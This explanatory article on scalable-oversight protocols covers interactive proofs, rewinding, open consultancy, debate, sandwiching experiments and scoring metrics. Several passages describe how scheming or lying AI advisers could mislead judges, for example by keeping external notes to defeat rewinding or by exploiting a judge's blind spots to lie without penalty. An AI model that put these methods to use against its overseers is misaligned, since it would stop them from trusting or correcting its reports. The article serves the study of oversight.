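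The last protocol also handles fragile computations, and the judge needs to ask the oracle only one question. It requires the oracle to behave like a low-degree polynomial, which makes the trick with the switches work again. Alice commits to one polynomial that encodes all her questions and another that encodes all the answers. The judge picks a random point and asks the oracle what the answer should be there. A single false answer changes the second polynomial almost everywhere, so one random point is very likely to expose it. Chen, Kalai and Xi note that any database, such as a copy of the web, has a polynomial version. But someone the judge trusts has to evaluate that version at points that aren't entries in the database, which generally means combining all the entries. A human rater's opinions have no known polynomial version, so this protocol is of little help with the contract.

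### Does debate assume an honest debater?

Chen, Kalai and Xi criticise debate for assuming that the two models have the right incentives and equal abilities, and that one of them is truthful. They think these assumptions may be unrealistic, and they worry most about the last one.

The original proposal, however, doesn't designate an honest debater. Self-play makes the debaters equally able, and Irving and colleagues predict that training them with a reward for winning will make them honest.

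That prediction can fail, as in Barnes's prime-number example, where an honest Bob loses. The criticism therefore seems to describe accurately what the debate theorems guarantee. Under them, debate is sure to catch a false claim only if Bob can find the flaw, or at least put sensible probabilities on where it might be, and has a reason to do so. By contrast, a single-prover protocol catches the false claim whatever the prover's goal is.

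But besides robustness, these protocols need an exact description of the computation, so that the judge lacks only the time to carry it out. "Ask a rater about each clause, then apply this rule" is such a description, while "draft a contract the company won't regret" is not. Doubly-efficient debate has a similar requirement. Chen, Kalai and Xi leave open how to verify a task that nobody can describe this precisely, and which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

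### Saving and restoring the prover

The code in step 2 is there to stop Alice from adapting her answers to the judge's earlier questions. A developer that runs the model on its own machines can prevent this without cryptography. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewindable interactive proof, in which the judge saves the model's state, asks a question, and restores the saved state before asking another.

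Suppose Alice has worked out her list but hasn't sent it. The judge saves her state and asks for entry 212. It then restores her to the saved state and asks for entry 655. She can still lie, but she can't fit her second answer to the first, because she doesn't remember giving it. So her answers are the same as if she had written down the whole list in advance.

In the full protocol, Alice's hidden list also records every step of the computation, in an error-correcting code that lets the judge test the whole record by reading a few symbols. The judge then checks a random sample of about 1.8/ε oracle answers, or 36 for the contract with ε = 5%. One run has at most a 1/3 chance of accepting a false verdict, and the judge can make this chance as small as needed by repeating the run. The guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. It requires robustness only for the input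 being judged, so a contract well away from the 5% cut-off qualifies even though others do not.

A restored model is much like a second prover who can't communicate with the first, and Guan and colleagues prove that the two arrangements can verify the same problems. Nobody rewards the restored copy for contradicting the original, so the two aren't opponents. The judge can still reach a robust verdict because the second interview is isolated from the first.

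Guan and colleagues stress that the guarantee from rewinding fails when a lying prover can leave itself notes in external storage that the judge does not rewind. A model with access to a file or a website would have to lose that access during the proof, or the judge would have to restore the file or website as well. Guan and colleagues also do not count the resources each restore uses, although in practice it means copying the model's state.

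Guan and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small classifier that guesses a digit from six visible pixels, and it was right for 59.4% of random six-pixel views. The computation consulted it on many random views of one image and took a majority vote on whether the image showed a particular digit. As the number of views varied from 256 to about 67 million, the judge needed a median of 74 to 80 oracle queries at every size for an error of about 2⁻⁴⁰, or less than one in a trillion. This is because the number of queries depends on the computation's robustness rather than its size. Typically, about 30% of the oracle's answers would have had to change to reverse a verdict.

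Only the judge saved time. At the largest size, the judge took about an eighth as long as running the computation directly, while the prover took about 60 times as long as a direct run. The prover's ratio would be lower if each query went to a person or a large model, because the experiment used precomputed answers that took almost no time to look up.

Guan and colleagues present this as a proof of concept with clear limits. They selected 50 images whose verdicts were robust and drew the views at random, whereas a debater would choose which pixels to reveal. The judge could also have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about as many views itself, as in the contract with the simple 5% rule. The experiment measures the resources the protocol uses, but gives little evidence of how often real oversight tasks meet its conditions.

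### When the human sometimes makes mistakes

The protocols so far assume a sound checker, but in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc allow for a human checker who sometimes makes mistakes.

In their example, an organiser has to decide whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. The organiser lists all the requirements, draws one at random, such as the rule that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap, and asks the model for the relevant entries. The organiser then compares those entries with the original records. If a check fails, the organiser rejects the schedule immediately. Each passed check adds evidence, and the organiser accepts the schedule once the evidence reaches a level fixed in advance, or rejects it if time runs out first.

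Let p be the probability that a random check exposes a false claim if the person carries it out correctly, and let c be the lowest probability that the person does so. A false claim then passes one check with a probability of at most 1 − cp. The evidence starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by 1/(1 − cp). The person accepts when it reaches 1/δ, where δ is the chosen error level. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc prove two bounds:

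- The person accepts a false claim with a probability of at most δ, however the model adapts its answers.
- The person accepts a true claim with at least the probability obtained by multiplying, over all the rounds, the chance that the model answers adequately and the chance that the person checks correctly. This assumes there is time for enough rounds.

The two bounds trade off against each other, because each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass but gives a true claim another chance to fail. The table applies both bounds to the contract. It assumes that at least 5% of the clauses in a bad contract are bad and none in a good one are, so p = 5%. It also assumes that the permitted error δ is 5% and that the model always answers adequately.

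| Probability of a correct check (c) | Passed checks needed | Guaranteed probability of accepting a good contract |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 100% |
| 99.9% | 59 | 94% |
| 99% | 60 | 55% |
| 95% | 62 | 4% |

A somewhat careless reader needs only three more checks than a perfect one to keep bad contracts out, but the guaranteed chance of accepting a good contract almost disappears, because one misread clause can get the contract rejected. The last column gives minimum probabilities, and the actual ones are higher if some mistakes still let a good clause pass. A rule that allowed an occasional failed check, instead of rejecting after the first, might accept more good contracts.

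Random draws are a poor way to find a single flaw here too. If a schedule has 1,000 requirements and violates one of them, a perfect checker needs 2,995 passed draws to reach the same error level, about three times as many as checking every requirement once. The organiser can also follow up suspicious answers, but the proof counts only the random checks. If half the checks follow hunches and half are random, the perfect reader of the contract needs 119 passed checks instead of 59.

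The value of c also has to hold after every possible conversation, including one in which the model tries to confuse the person. This amounts to assuming an exploitation-resistant judge, at least for small checks. Splitting a review into smaller parts could make each check easier. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc give a matrix multiplication example in which five small random checks meet both error targets, while doing the whole multiplication with the same total effort does not. But they assumed rather than measured the mental effort each check takes. Their simulations used language models in both roles, so they give no estimate of c for people.

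Zhang, Foster and Sedoc cite 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

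## Is one adviser enough if the truth is easier to argue for?

The single-prover protocols need an exact description of the task, which nobody can give for most of the advice people want. In *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger defends a way of relying on one adviser that needs no such description. It needs a truth-favouring judge instead, and it leaves the rest to training. His argument has four premises:

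1. On the question at hand, the best case for the true answer convinces the judge more than the best case for the false one.
2. The model can predict how convincing each case will be.
3. The model chooses which answer to argue for, and its reward is the probability the judge then gives to that answer.
4. Training succeeds, so the model does whatever earns the highest reward.

The model therefore chooses the true answer. The developer can then adopt its choice without an opponent or, after training, the judge. None of the premises requires the model to be honest, and Roger means the argument to cover scheming models, which pretend to cooperate while pursuing their own aims.

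Suppose the judge accepts the best true case 80% of the time and the best false case 60% of the time. A model then gets an average reward of 0.8 for arguing for the truth and 0.6 for arguing for the falsehood, so training pushes it towards the truth. The final answers are then always right, even though this judge rejects a fifth of true cases and would accept most false ones. In assigned consultancy, the same judge would be right only (80 + 40) / 2 = 60% of the time.

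### When the false case is more convincing

Suppose the two rates are swapped on a quarter of the questions, perhaps because the true answer is counterintuitive. The trained adviser then argues for the false answer on every question in that quarter.

| Procedure | Right on ordinary questions | Right on the swapped quarter | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained adviser, whose choice is final | 100% | 0% | 75% |
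| Trained adviser, but the judge accepts or rejects its answer | 80% | 20% | 65% |
| Assigned consultancy | 60% | 40% | 55% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The trained adviser has the best overall score but the worst score on the swapped quarter, where a coin toss would do better. Roger accepts this and says that anyone who knew a question was of this kind should decide at random instead of consulting an AI.

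An adviser can become less truthful by getting to know its judge better. The adviser in the table knows which questions belong to the swapped quarter. If it didn't, it would go by the averages, which are 75% for true cases and 65% for false ones, and argue for the truth every time. Its accuracy would be 100% and its average reward 0.75. Learning to recognise the swapped questions would raise its average reward to 0.8 but lower its accuracy to 75%.

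Two of Roger's own toy models depend on the same kind of ignorance. In one, the judge's reactions are very noisy. Suppose the true case scores 1 point on average and the false case scores -1, each with a standard deviation of 10. A judge who heard both cases once and chose the one with the higher score would be right about 56% of the time. An adviser that cannot predict the noise still does best by always arguing for the truth, because the true case has the higher average score.

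In the other model, the adviser supports its answers with quotations from a large collection of texts, and the judge, unknown to the adviser, reads only Spanish. A Spanish quotation for the true answer convinces the judge completely, and any other quotation leaves the judge at 50%. If 4% of the quotations are in Spanish, a debate ends with the right verdict 52% of the time. The adviser doesn't know when the judge will understand a quotation, so it always argues for the truth in case the judge does. But if it discovered that the judge reads only Spanish, it could lie the other 96% of the time without penalty. That makes the model less reassuring for very capable advisers, the ones scalable oversight is supposed to handle.

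### Debate can train an adviser too

These toy models compare a trained adviser with the verdict of a single debate. A researcher who had run debate experiments objected to this comparison in a reply to *Open consultancy*. A model rewarded for winning debates also learns to choose the answer it expects to win with, and then defends it against the next most promising one. In the noisy example, the true answer wins 56% of debates, so a model trained on those debates would learn to give it every time. Roger agreed that he had overlooked this.

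As in the original debate proposal, the user then doesn't need to run the debate. Roger suggests a similar scheme, "distilled debate", in which a model learns to predict how a debate would end and the user adopts its prediction. An opponent may therefore be necessary only during training. The debate judge also doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as the true answer to each question wins more than half of the debates and the model learns this.

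Another of Roger's arguments for a lone adviser is that it can reason before choosing an answer. Suppose the truth of a mathematical statement depends on a long calculation whose result nobody can guess. A debater with an assigned side takes a risk by doing the calculation in front of the judge, since half the time it will support the other side. An open consultant can do the calculation first and then argue for the result, and the judge might even reward this as a sign of good faith.

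The researcher replied that a debater could also try many lines of reasoning before choosing an answer. Roger thought this would work for the true side but badly for the false one, because a model that keeps sampling calculations until one gives the wrong result will produce a poor argument. He proposed giving the judge the open consultant's reasoning as evidence within a debate, which would keep the calculation and still let someone attack it. However, he expected arguments about the calculation to be less truth-seeking than ordinary debate arguments.

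### Does hearing both cases change their order?

Akbir Khan, who has also run debate experiments, raised the objection about the two proofs concerning the square root of 3. He was disputing Roger's first premise. Khan sees no reason to expect the true case to be more convincing in a consultancy on the kind of question that scalable oversight is about. In a debate, he argues, comparing the two cases helps the judge identify the true one.

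He adds that the acceptance rates in a debate have to sum to 100%, while those in a consultancy can sum to anything. In a consultancy, a judge might accept the true proof and the false proof 90% of the time each. In a debate, at least one of those rates has to fall. The judge is forced to choose between the proofs, but could still accept the true one 20% of the time and the false one 80%. Debate helps the truth only if the exchange brings out evidence against the false proof, such as the step where it goes wrong.

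The disagreement is therefore about two orderings, one for cases the judge hears separately and one for cases the judge hears together. The table assumes that training succeeds under both protocols.

| Heard alone | Heard side by side | Lone adviser learns to give | Debater learns to give | An opponent is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True case ahead | True case ahead | The true answer | The true answer | Unnecessary |
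| False case ahead | True case ahead | The false answer | The true answer | Necessary |
| True case ahead | False case ahead | The true answer | The false answer | Harmful |
| False case ahead | False case ahead | The false answer | The false answer | No help |

If the two cases are equally convincing, as with the proofs about the square root of 3, the reward gives a lone adviser no reason to prefer the truth, and a scheming adviser can argue for whichever side suits it. An opponent could do harm by distracting the judge with irrelevant information, the one situation in which Roger says assigned consultancy might beat debate. On the swapped quarter in the earlier example, debate helps only if hearing both cases makes the true one more convincing than the false one.

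Khan concedes that open consultancy works when the truth is easier to argue for, and he thinks it is a better baseline than assigned consultancy for research on AI control. The main worry in that field is that a model may be working against overseers who have limited time to audit it, rather than that it knows things they can't follow. But when the false answer is easier to argue for, he prefers assigned consultancy, because a scheming model that picks its own side would use every such question to mislead the judge. The figures above support this preference. On the swapped quarter, accuracy was 40% with assigned consultancy and 0% with open consultancy, though both are worse than a coin toss.

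Roger concedes that debate will probably work better for very smart AIs, especially if they gain little from reasoning before they answer, because how arguments interact often matters. He also accepts that he may have overstated the advantage of open over assigned consultancy. He maintains that only experiments can show when these interactions start to matter, and for which tasks. In the original post, he gave open consultancy a 70% chance of beating both alternatives on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts. He gave the version that reasons first a 50% chance on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

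Khan seems right that Roger assumes what is in doubt, and Roger seems right that comparison doesn't guarantee it either. Roger's fallback is that developers should be able to identify and avoid the kinds of question on which the judge has no useful signal. That may be hard. A developer who tested the judge on similar questions with known answers would find that it accepts true cases 75% of the time and false ones 65%. These averages look fine, but they hide the quarter of questions on which the judge accepts false cases more often than true ones. To find those questions, the developer would have to sort the test questions by some feature that happens to correlate with the judge's mistakes.

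### What the adviser has to know and want

Even if the judge favours the truth on every question, the adviser can only report what it believes. Commenting on the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, Roger described open consultancy as a way to extract a model's beliefs, not to catch its mistakes. If the model misreads a clause, it will argue for the wrong verdict, with no second model to correct it. An opponent with the same misreading wouldn't correct it either, but one that reread the clause might.

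Kenton and colleagues also scored open consultancy differently from how Roger intended. They counted the judge's verdict on the consultant's case as the final answer, because they wanted to know what feedback the consultant would receive in training. Roger would instead take the trained consultant's answer as final. In the first example, the judge's verdict is right 80% of the time and the trained consultant's answer is right 100% of the time.

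Premise 4 is an empirical claim, and Roger said in the same discussion that the experiment he most wanted to see would test it. A researcher would train a consultant to be as convincing as possible and let it choose its side. It might learn to argue for what it believes, or for falsehoods that are more convincing. He also suggested adding a small bonus for bad answers, to see how strongly the training pushes towards honesty. If the judge accepted true answers 80% of the time and false ones 60% of the time, a bonus of 0.05 for lying would still leave honesty with the higher average reward, 0.8 compared with 0.65. If the rates were 62% and 60%, the same bonus would give lying the higher reward, 0.65 compared with 0.62.

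The judge also must not rely on the consultant's track record. If it learns that the consultant nearly always picks the right side, it might accept every argument, and the consultant would earn the full reward whatever it said. *Open consultancy* therefore recommends that the judge score each case as if a coin toss had chosen the consultant's side. Developers could train such a judge on similar questions with known answers, using consultants who argue for randomly assigned sides.

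Roger lists three ways in which both open consultancy and debate can fail. First, a model might cause a catastrophe with a few actions, before training has corrected it. Second, it might avoid trying its best arguments, so training can't reinforce them. Debaters could do this too, since opposed rewards only reinforce winning arguments they have already tried. Third, a model might be so persuasive that it can argue equally well for anything, so the judge no longer favours the truth under either protocol.

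### A seller who can withhold but not lie

Economists have asked a similar question about lobbyists, sellers and other interested parties. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examine the common belief that competition between such parties brings out all the relevant information. They assume the information is verifiable, so a party can withhold some of it but can't get away with a false claim. They find that one party may be enough if the person deciding is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the issue and what the party wants.

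For example, a house for sale might have a grade from 1 to 5, with each grade equally likely. The seller has a surveyor's report that proves the grade. She can show the report or withhold it, but she can't forge it, and she wants the buyer to believe the grade is as high as possible.

A trusting buyer who sees no report assumes the average grade, 3. The seller therefore shows the report if the grade is 4 or 5 and hides it if the grade is 1 or 2. A sceptical buyer reasons that a seller with a 4 or 5 would have shown the report, so a hidden report must contain a 3 or less, which is 2 on average. But then a seller with a 3 does better by showing the report. That leaves grades 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so a seller with a 2 shows it as well. A missing report can then only mean a 1, so the buyer always learns the grade, even when the seller would prefer to hide it.

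The trusting buyer needs a second source. Suppose a rival seller has a copy of the report and wants the buyer to think badly of the house. The rival will show any grade below 3.

| True grade | Sceptical buyer, seller only | Trusting buyer, seller only | Trusting buyer, seller and rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The buyer's starting assumption doesn't matter here, because one of the two parties gains by correcting any wrong belief. If the buyer assumed 5 instead of 3, the rival would reveal any lower grade. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication and prior knowledge. But adding an estate agent on commission wouldn't help the trusting buyer, because the agent would hide the same reports as the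 seller. Milgrom and Roberts also find that in some settings competition isn't enough by itself, and the person deciding needs a sophisticated scepticism too.

### How much of this carries over to an AI adviser?

An adviser that is only allowed to quote from a document, with software checking every quotation, is in much the same position as the seller. It can choose misleading passages but can't invent any. An adviser that writes its own arguments is in a different position, because the judge may be unable to tell a false step from a true one.

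The house buyer can also read the whole report in a minute, unlike the judge with the 1,000-clause contract. If that judge assumed that every clause it hadn't seen was harmful, it would reject good and bad contracts alike. The buyer's scepticism works because a seller with good news can easily prove it. An adviser often can't do this for a reliable judge who has little time.

The judge also doesn't usually know what evidence the adviser has. Suppose half of all sellers never had a survey done, whatever the grade of their house, and the buyer can't tell which sellers these are. A missing report could then mean either a low grade or no survey. A sceptical buyer's best estimate of the grade is about 2.6, so sellers whose report gives a 1 or a 2 hide it, and the buyer overestimates their houses. A rival with a copy of the report would expose them. An opposing debater that is a copy of the adviser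 and reads the same document closely resembles that rival.

Some of these conditions can be relaxed. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) studies a sender who gathers information in secret and has a limited ability to misreport it. In equilibrium, the receiver is as sceptical as possible and learns everything the sender discovered. This is encouraging for the single adviser, but the receiver does not learn what the sender could have looked up and didn't. For example, if the adviser never searches the contract for harmful clauses, it will have none to disclose.

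The buyer in the example knows that the seller wants a high price. An open consultant is rewarded for being believed, whichever answer it gives, so it has no preferred answer for the judge to allow for. If it is scheming, it does prefer one answer, but the judge doesn't know which. Assigning sides partly removes this uncertainty, because the judge knows which answer each debater is supposed to argue for.

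Judges also differ in how sceptical they are. The AI judge that believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time behaved more like the trusting buyer, who needs to hear from a rival. A judge who asked why the consultant had no better quotation would be closer to the sceptical buyer. Roger's scheme also needs some scepticism, since the judge should mark a case down if it is weaker than the usual case for a true answer.

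A second party can also make things worse. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that if disclosing verifiable information is costly, then under some conditions each sender discloses less when the others disclose more, and the receiver can end up worse off with more senders. If concealing or falsifying information is costly instead, each sender reveals more when the others do. An AI debater might fit the first case because its space is limited, or the second because good false arguments are difficult to construct. The theory predicts opposite effects in the two cases, so it doesn't settle whether a second debater helps.

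### Advice the judge cannot check

Scepticism is much less useful if the judge can't verify anything. Suppose an adviser always wants a client to spend £1 million more than is best for the client. The adviser will add £1 million to each figure if the client believes it, and £2 million if the client subtracts a million to compensate. However the client interprets the figures, the adviser has no incentive to be exactly honest, although rough advice such as "high" or "low" may still be credible.

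In *A model of expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan study a decision-maker who consults two biased experts one after the other. Consulting the second expert never helps if both lean the same way, but always helps if they lean in opposite directions. Even then, a single round of advice can't bring out everything the experts know, though a longer debate with rebuttals may. For the client, this would mean adding an adviser who always wants to spend too little and letting the two advisers answer each other.

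How strongly this supports debate depends on what the experts want. In models of this kind, an expert's preferred decision changes with the facts. The adviser who wants an extra million still wants a small budget for a small project. A debater rewarded only for winning prefers the same decision whatever the facts are.

Debate doesn't help a judge who can check nothing. Say Alice argues "yes", Bob argues "no", and the judge initially finds both answers equally likely. Alice can say the same things whether "yes" is true or false, and so can Bob. They are therefore playing the same game in both cases, and if both play it perfectly, Alice's chance of winning doesn't depend on whether she is right. If it is 70%, the judge is right 70% of the time when the answer is "yes" and 30% of the time when it is "no", or 50% on average. A lone adviser would do no better, since it could make the same case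 for either answer. For opposed rewards to help, Alice must be able to do something when she is right that she can't do when she is wrong, such as point to a clause that the judge can read.

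## How are debate and its rivals measured?

Only experiments can show whether being right lets real debaters do something they can't do when they are wrong. These experiments need questions that are too hard for the judge but whose answers the researchers know. With a truly superhuman model, there might be nobody who knows the answers, so researchers imitate that situation with present-day models.

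### A model between two groups of people

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, in which a model's knowledge of a task falls between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model without help from the experts, who only assess the result. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gives Cotra's example of medical advice. A language model has been trained on far more medical research than any one doctor has read, but also on many outdated findings and uninformed opinions. People without medical training try to get only sound advice from it, and doctors then look for mistakes. The aim is a method that works the first time, so that the doctors are no longer needed.

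Experts are expensive, so debate experiments usually replace them with an answer key. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues also replaced the non-experts with weaker models. Some tasks have no answer key. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a non-expert guides a model as it writes a product requirements document, and an expert evaluation measures how closely the document matches what the user wanted.

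The design fails if the non-experts already know too much. Bowman and colleagues gave five people exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. They gave five other people questions from QuALITY, with five minutes for a 5,000-word story. They excluded one person from each group who, without help, did far better than the others and better than the AI assistant. The remaining participants, who could chat with the assistant, scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they had without it.

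A person and a model can score higher together than either does alone, even if the person never checks the model's answers. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of some yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 70%. A model is right 75% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the model on the others, the team scores 40% + 0.75 × 60% = 85%. The team would do no better than the model alone if the model made mistakes only on questions the person can't answer.

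Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation Bias*, 2026) reanalysed the transcripts and suspect that this happened on MMLU. Conversations that led to a right answer averaged 4.5 human turns, and those that led to a wrong one averaged 5.6. This is only suggestive, because people may talk longer about harder questions. The pattern did not appear on QuALITY, where participants had no time to read the story and so had little knowledge of their own to use.

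### Making the judge weaker

Researchers have several ways to put the judge at a disadvantage, and each changes a different kind of reliability.

| Design | What the judge lacks | Effect on the judge's reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | The article or story | Less accurate, but possibly still a sound checker of quotations |
| Smaller model | General ability | Less accurate, and less sound on small steps |
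| Less reasoning | A chance to think before answering | Meant to lower both |
| Missing tool | A calculator, for example | Less accurate, and less sound on arithmetic |

In a hidden-information task, the debaters can read a text that the judge can't. Kenton and colleagues gave judges a tool that verified whether quotations came from the text, which comes close to the theorists' sound checker. Every judge they tested did best when it could read the text itself, so the judges' main disadvantage was not having access to it. This setting favours debate, because the debater who is right can often point to a passage that the other can't match.

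A superhuman model would presumably also reason better than its judge, so Kenton and colleagues added tasks in which no text is hidden from the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. A weaker judge may misunderstand the step that decides the debate, so these tasks test for a failure that the theory assumes won't happen.

The debaters could reason privately before speaking, while the judge normally had to answer at once. When Kenton and colleagues let the judge reason first, its accuracy fell or didn't clearly change, so preventing a judge from reasoning first isn't a dependable way to weaken it. They suspect that weak judges who reason for themselves pay less attention to the debaters' better reasoning.

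None of these designs sets how well the judge resists exploitation or whether it favours the truth. Researchers have to measure both.

### The choice of baseline can decide the result

Suppose a judge follows a lone adviser 90% of the time, whether the adviser is right or wrong. Under assigned consultancy, the adviser argues for the right answer half the time, so the judge is right in 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50% of cases. Under open consultancy with an adviser who is right 85% of the time, the same judge is right in 0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 10% = 78% of cases. If the judge scored 70% after debates on the same questions, debate would be 20 points better than assigned consultancy but 8 points worse than open consultancy.

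The case for assigned consultancy is that it works as a stress test. Developers have trained current models to be honest, so an adviser who chooses its own side is usually right, and a judge can do well by believing it. This may not hold for a future model that has learned to deceive its judge. Assigning sides also gives the experimenter as many wrong advisers as right ones. If advisers chose their own sides and were right 85% of the time, the judge would have an error to catch on only 15 of 100 questions.

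Kenton and colleagues concede that assigned consultancy is probably a weak baseline because it handicaps the single adviser. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, say that beating it shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether a developer should replace a usually correct adviser with a debate.

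Recchia and colleagues recommend open consultancy as a baseline. In practice, people know that a model is usually right, and knowing this may keep them from noticing its mistakes. An experiment in which the adviser is wrong half the time can't detect this effect. Recchia and colleagues also knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as the adviser.

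Open consultancy has the opposite weakness. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate it with OpenTrust, a protocol in which the adviser chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose answers to a sample of school mathematics problems, it was right over 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would score over 90% for accuracy without any oversight. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a judge who always accepted the consultant's choice would have been right on 88% of hidden-information questions, 84% of text questions without a hidden article and 71% of questions with images, because the consultant chose correctly that often.

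A single average can't settle the dispute, because it combines two figures that the two baselines weight differently. The first is how often the judge is right when the adviser is right, and the second is how often the judge is right when the adviser is wrong. The judge in the example scores 90% on the first and 10% on the second, which shows that it isn't checking anything. Kenton and colleagues report both figures for their open protocols. The second figure can still differ between the two baselines, because an adviser that chooses its own side tends to be wrong on difficult questions, while an adviser assigned a side by coin toss also argues for wrong answers to easy ones.

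### Scoring the verdicts

Judge accuracy is easy to interpret when half the answers are right, but in an open protocol most answers may be right. If 70 of 100 answers are right, a judge who always says "right" is 70% accurate.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) uses macro-F1 as its main measure. Precision is the share of the answers the judge accepted that are right, and recall is the share of all right answers that the judge accepted. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for the answers the judge called wrong.

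The judge who always says "right" has a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 1 on right answers, which gives an F1 of 0.82. It finds no wrong answers, so its F1 on those is 0 and its macro-F1 is 0.41. Another judge accepts 60 of the 70 right answers and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones. Its F1 is 0.86 on right answers and 0.67 on wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.76. The table also includes a judge who tosses a coin.

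| Measure | Always says "right" | Tosses a coin | Accepts 60 of 70, rejects 20 of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 50% | 80% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 50% | 76% |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Matthews correlation | 0 | 0 | 0.52 |

This problem arose in one experiment by Elasky and colleagues, where a Claude Opus 4.5 judge agreed with every answer the consultant gave. Its accuracy was 60.8%, but its macro-F1 was only 0.378.

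Macro-F1 has its own bias. Neither of the first two judges can tell right from wrong, but the coin toss scores higher because it uses both verdicts. In a comment on the post, Julian Michael noted that judges tend to agree with a lone consultant and to divide their verdicts more evenly in a debate, so macro-F1 could favour debate even if both sets of verdicts were random. He also questioned whether a critic who is free to agree with the proposer tests debate at all. He thinks oversight research has to test models that are working against the judge.

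Elasky and colleagues replied with two measures that don't have this bias. Youden's J is the share of right answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. For the third judge in the table, that is 60/70 − 10/30 = 0.52. A judge that accepts answers at random scores 0 on average, however often it accepts. Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones. Debate kept its advantage on both measures for the model pairs where they had claimed one, but the size of the advantage depended on the measure. With one pair of models judging code, debate was ahead by 7.6 points on accuracy and 14.3 on balanced accuracy.

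The Matthews correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, is the ordinary correlation between verdicts and truth, with both coded as 0 or 1. If a judge gives only one verdict, the formula divides by zero, and researchers conventionally count the result as 0. Unlike Youden's J, the Matthews correlation depends on the share of answers that are right. If the third judge kept the same acceptance rates but 95% of the answers were right, its J would still be 0.52, while its Matthews correlation would fall to about 0.30. Comparing Matthews correlations across protocols can therefore mislead if one protocol's proposer is right more often.

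All of these measures treat a hesitant verdict and a confident one alike. A judge is calibrated if the answers it gives an 80% probability are right 80% of the time. Calibration matters when the judge's probability is used as the training reward. But a judge that always said 50% on balanced questions would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

Carro and colleagues collected confidence ratings from human judges, whose more confident judgments were more reliable. After reading a debate, the judges were right 61.3% of the time overall. They were right 74.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100, and 75.0% of the time when it was at least 85, though only 27.6% of judgments met that higher threshold. The judges rated their confidence from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident" instead of giving a probability, so the ratings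 can't be used to check whether they were calibrated.

### Scoring what training would reward

A judge's verdicts matter mainly because of what they teach the model. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that researchers should measure this directly, by comparing what the model earns for arguing truthfully with what it earns for arguing falsely. They call the result the agent score difference:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

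Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer when the model argues for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer when the model argues for that instead. The two come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A score of 0 means that the model does as well by lying as by telling the truth, and a negative score means that it does better by lying. OpenTrust scores 0, because its judge gives a probability of 1 to whatever the adviser says.

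The researcher therefore doesn't have to assume how often the adviser will lie. The score also makes direct answering easy to interpret as a baseline. If a model earns more for agreeing with what the judge already believes, its incentive to be truthful depends only on how often the judge is right without help.

In effect, the score measures how strongly a judge favours the truth. But Roger's argument for a single adviser requires the judge to favour the truth on every question, and a positive average doesn't show that. In the earlier example, where the judge's 80% and 60% are swapped on a quarter of the questions, the average score is still positive, at about 0.14.

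The logarithm also affects comparisons between protocols. If a debate judge gives the true side a probability of 0.6 and the false side 0.4, the score is 0.41. In the consultancy with 0.8 and 0.6, the gap in probability is also 0.2, but the score is only 0.29. If a developer used the judge's probability itself as the reward, the incentive for honesty would be the same in both cases.

In their own small test, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version based on squared errors, because the logarithm becomes infinite when a probability is 0. The test used 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Some of the models that argued had a calculator, but the judge did not. Debate had the highest score. They stress that the method relies on current models lying convincingly when told to. A model trained to be honest may argue badly for a false answer, which would make any protocol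 look safer than it is.

The most direct measure is the model's accuracy after training. As Roger argues, this can differ a lot from the judge's accuracy. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues prompted their models but didn't train them, and they describe their results as a proxy for what training would do.

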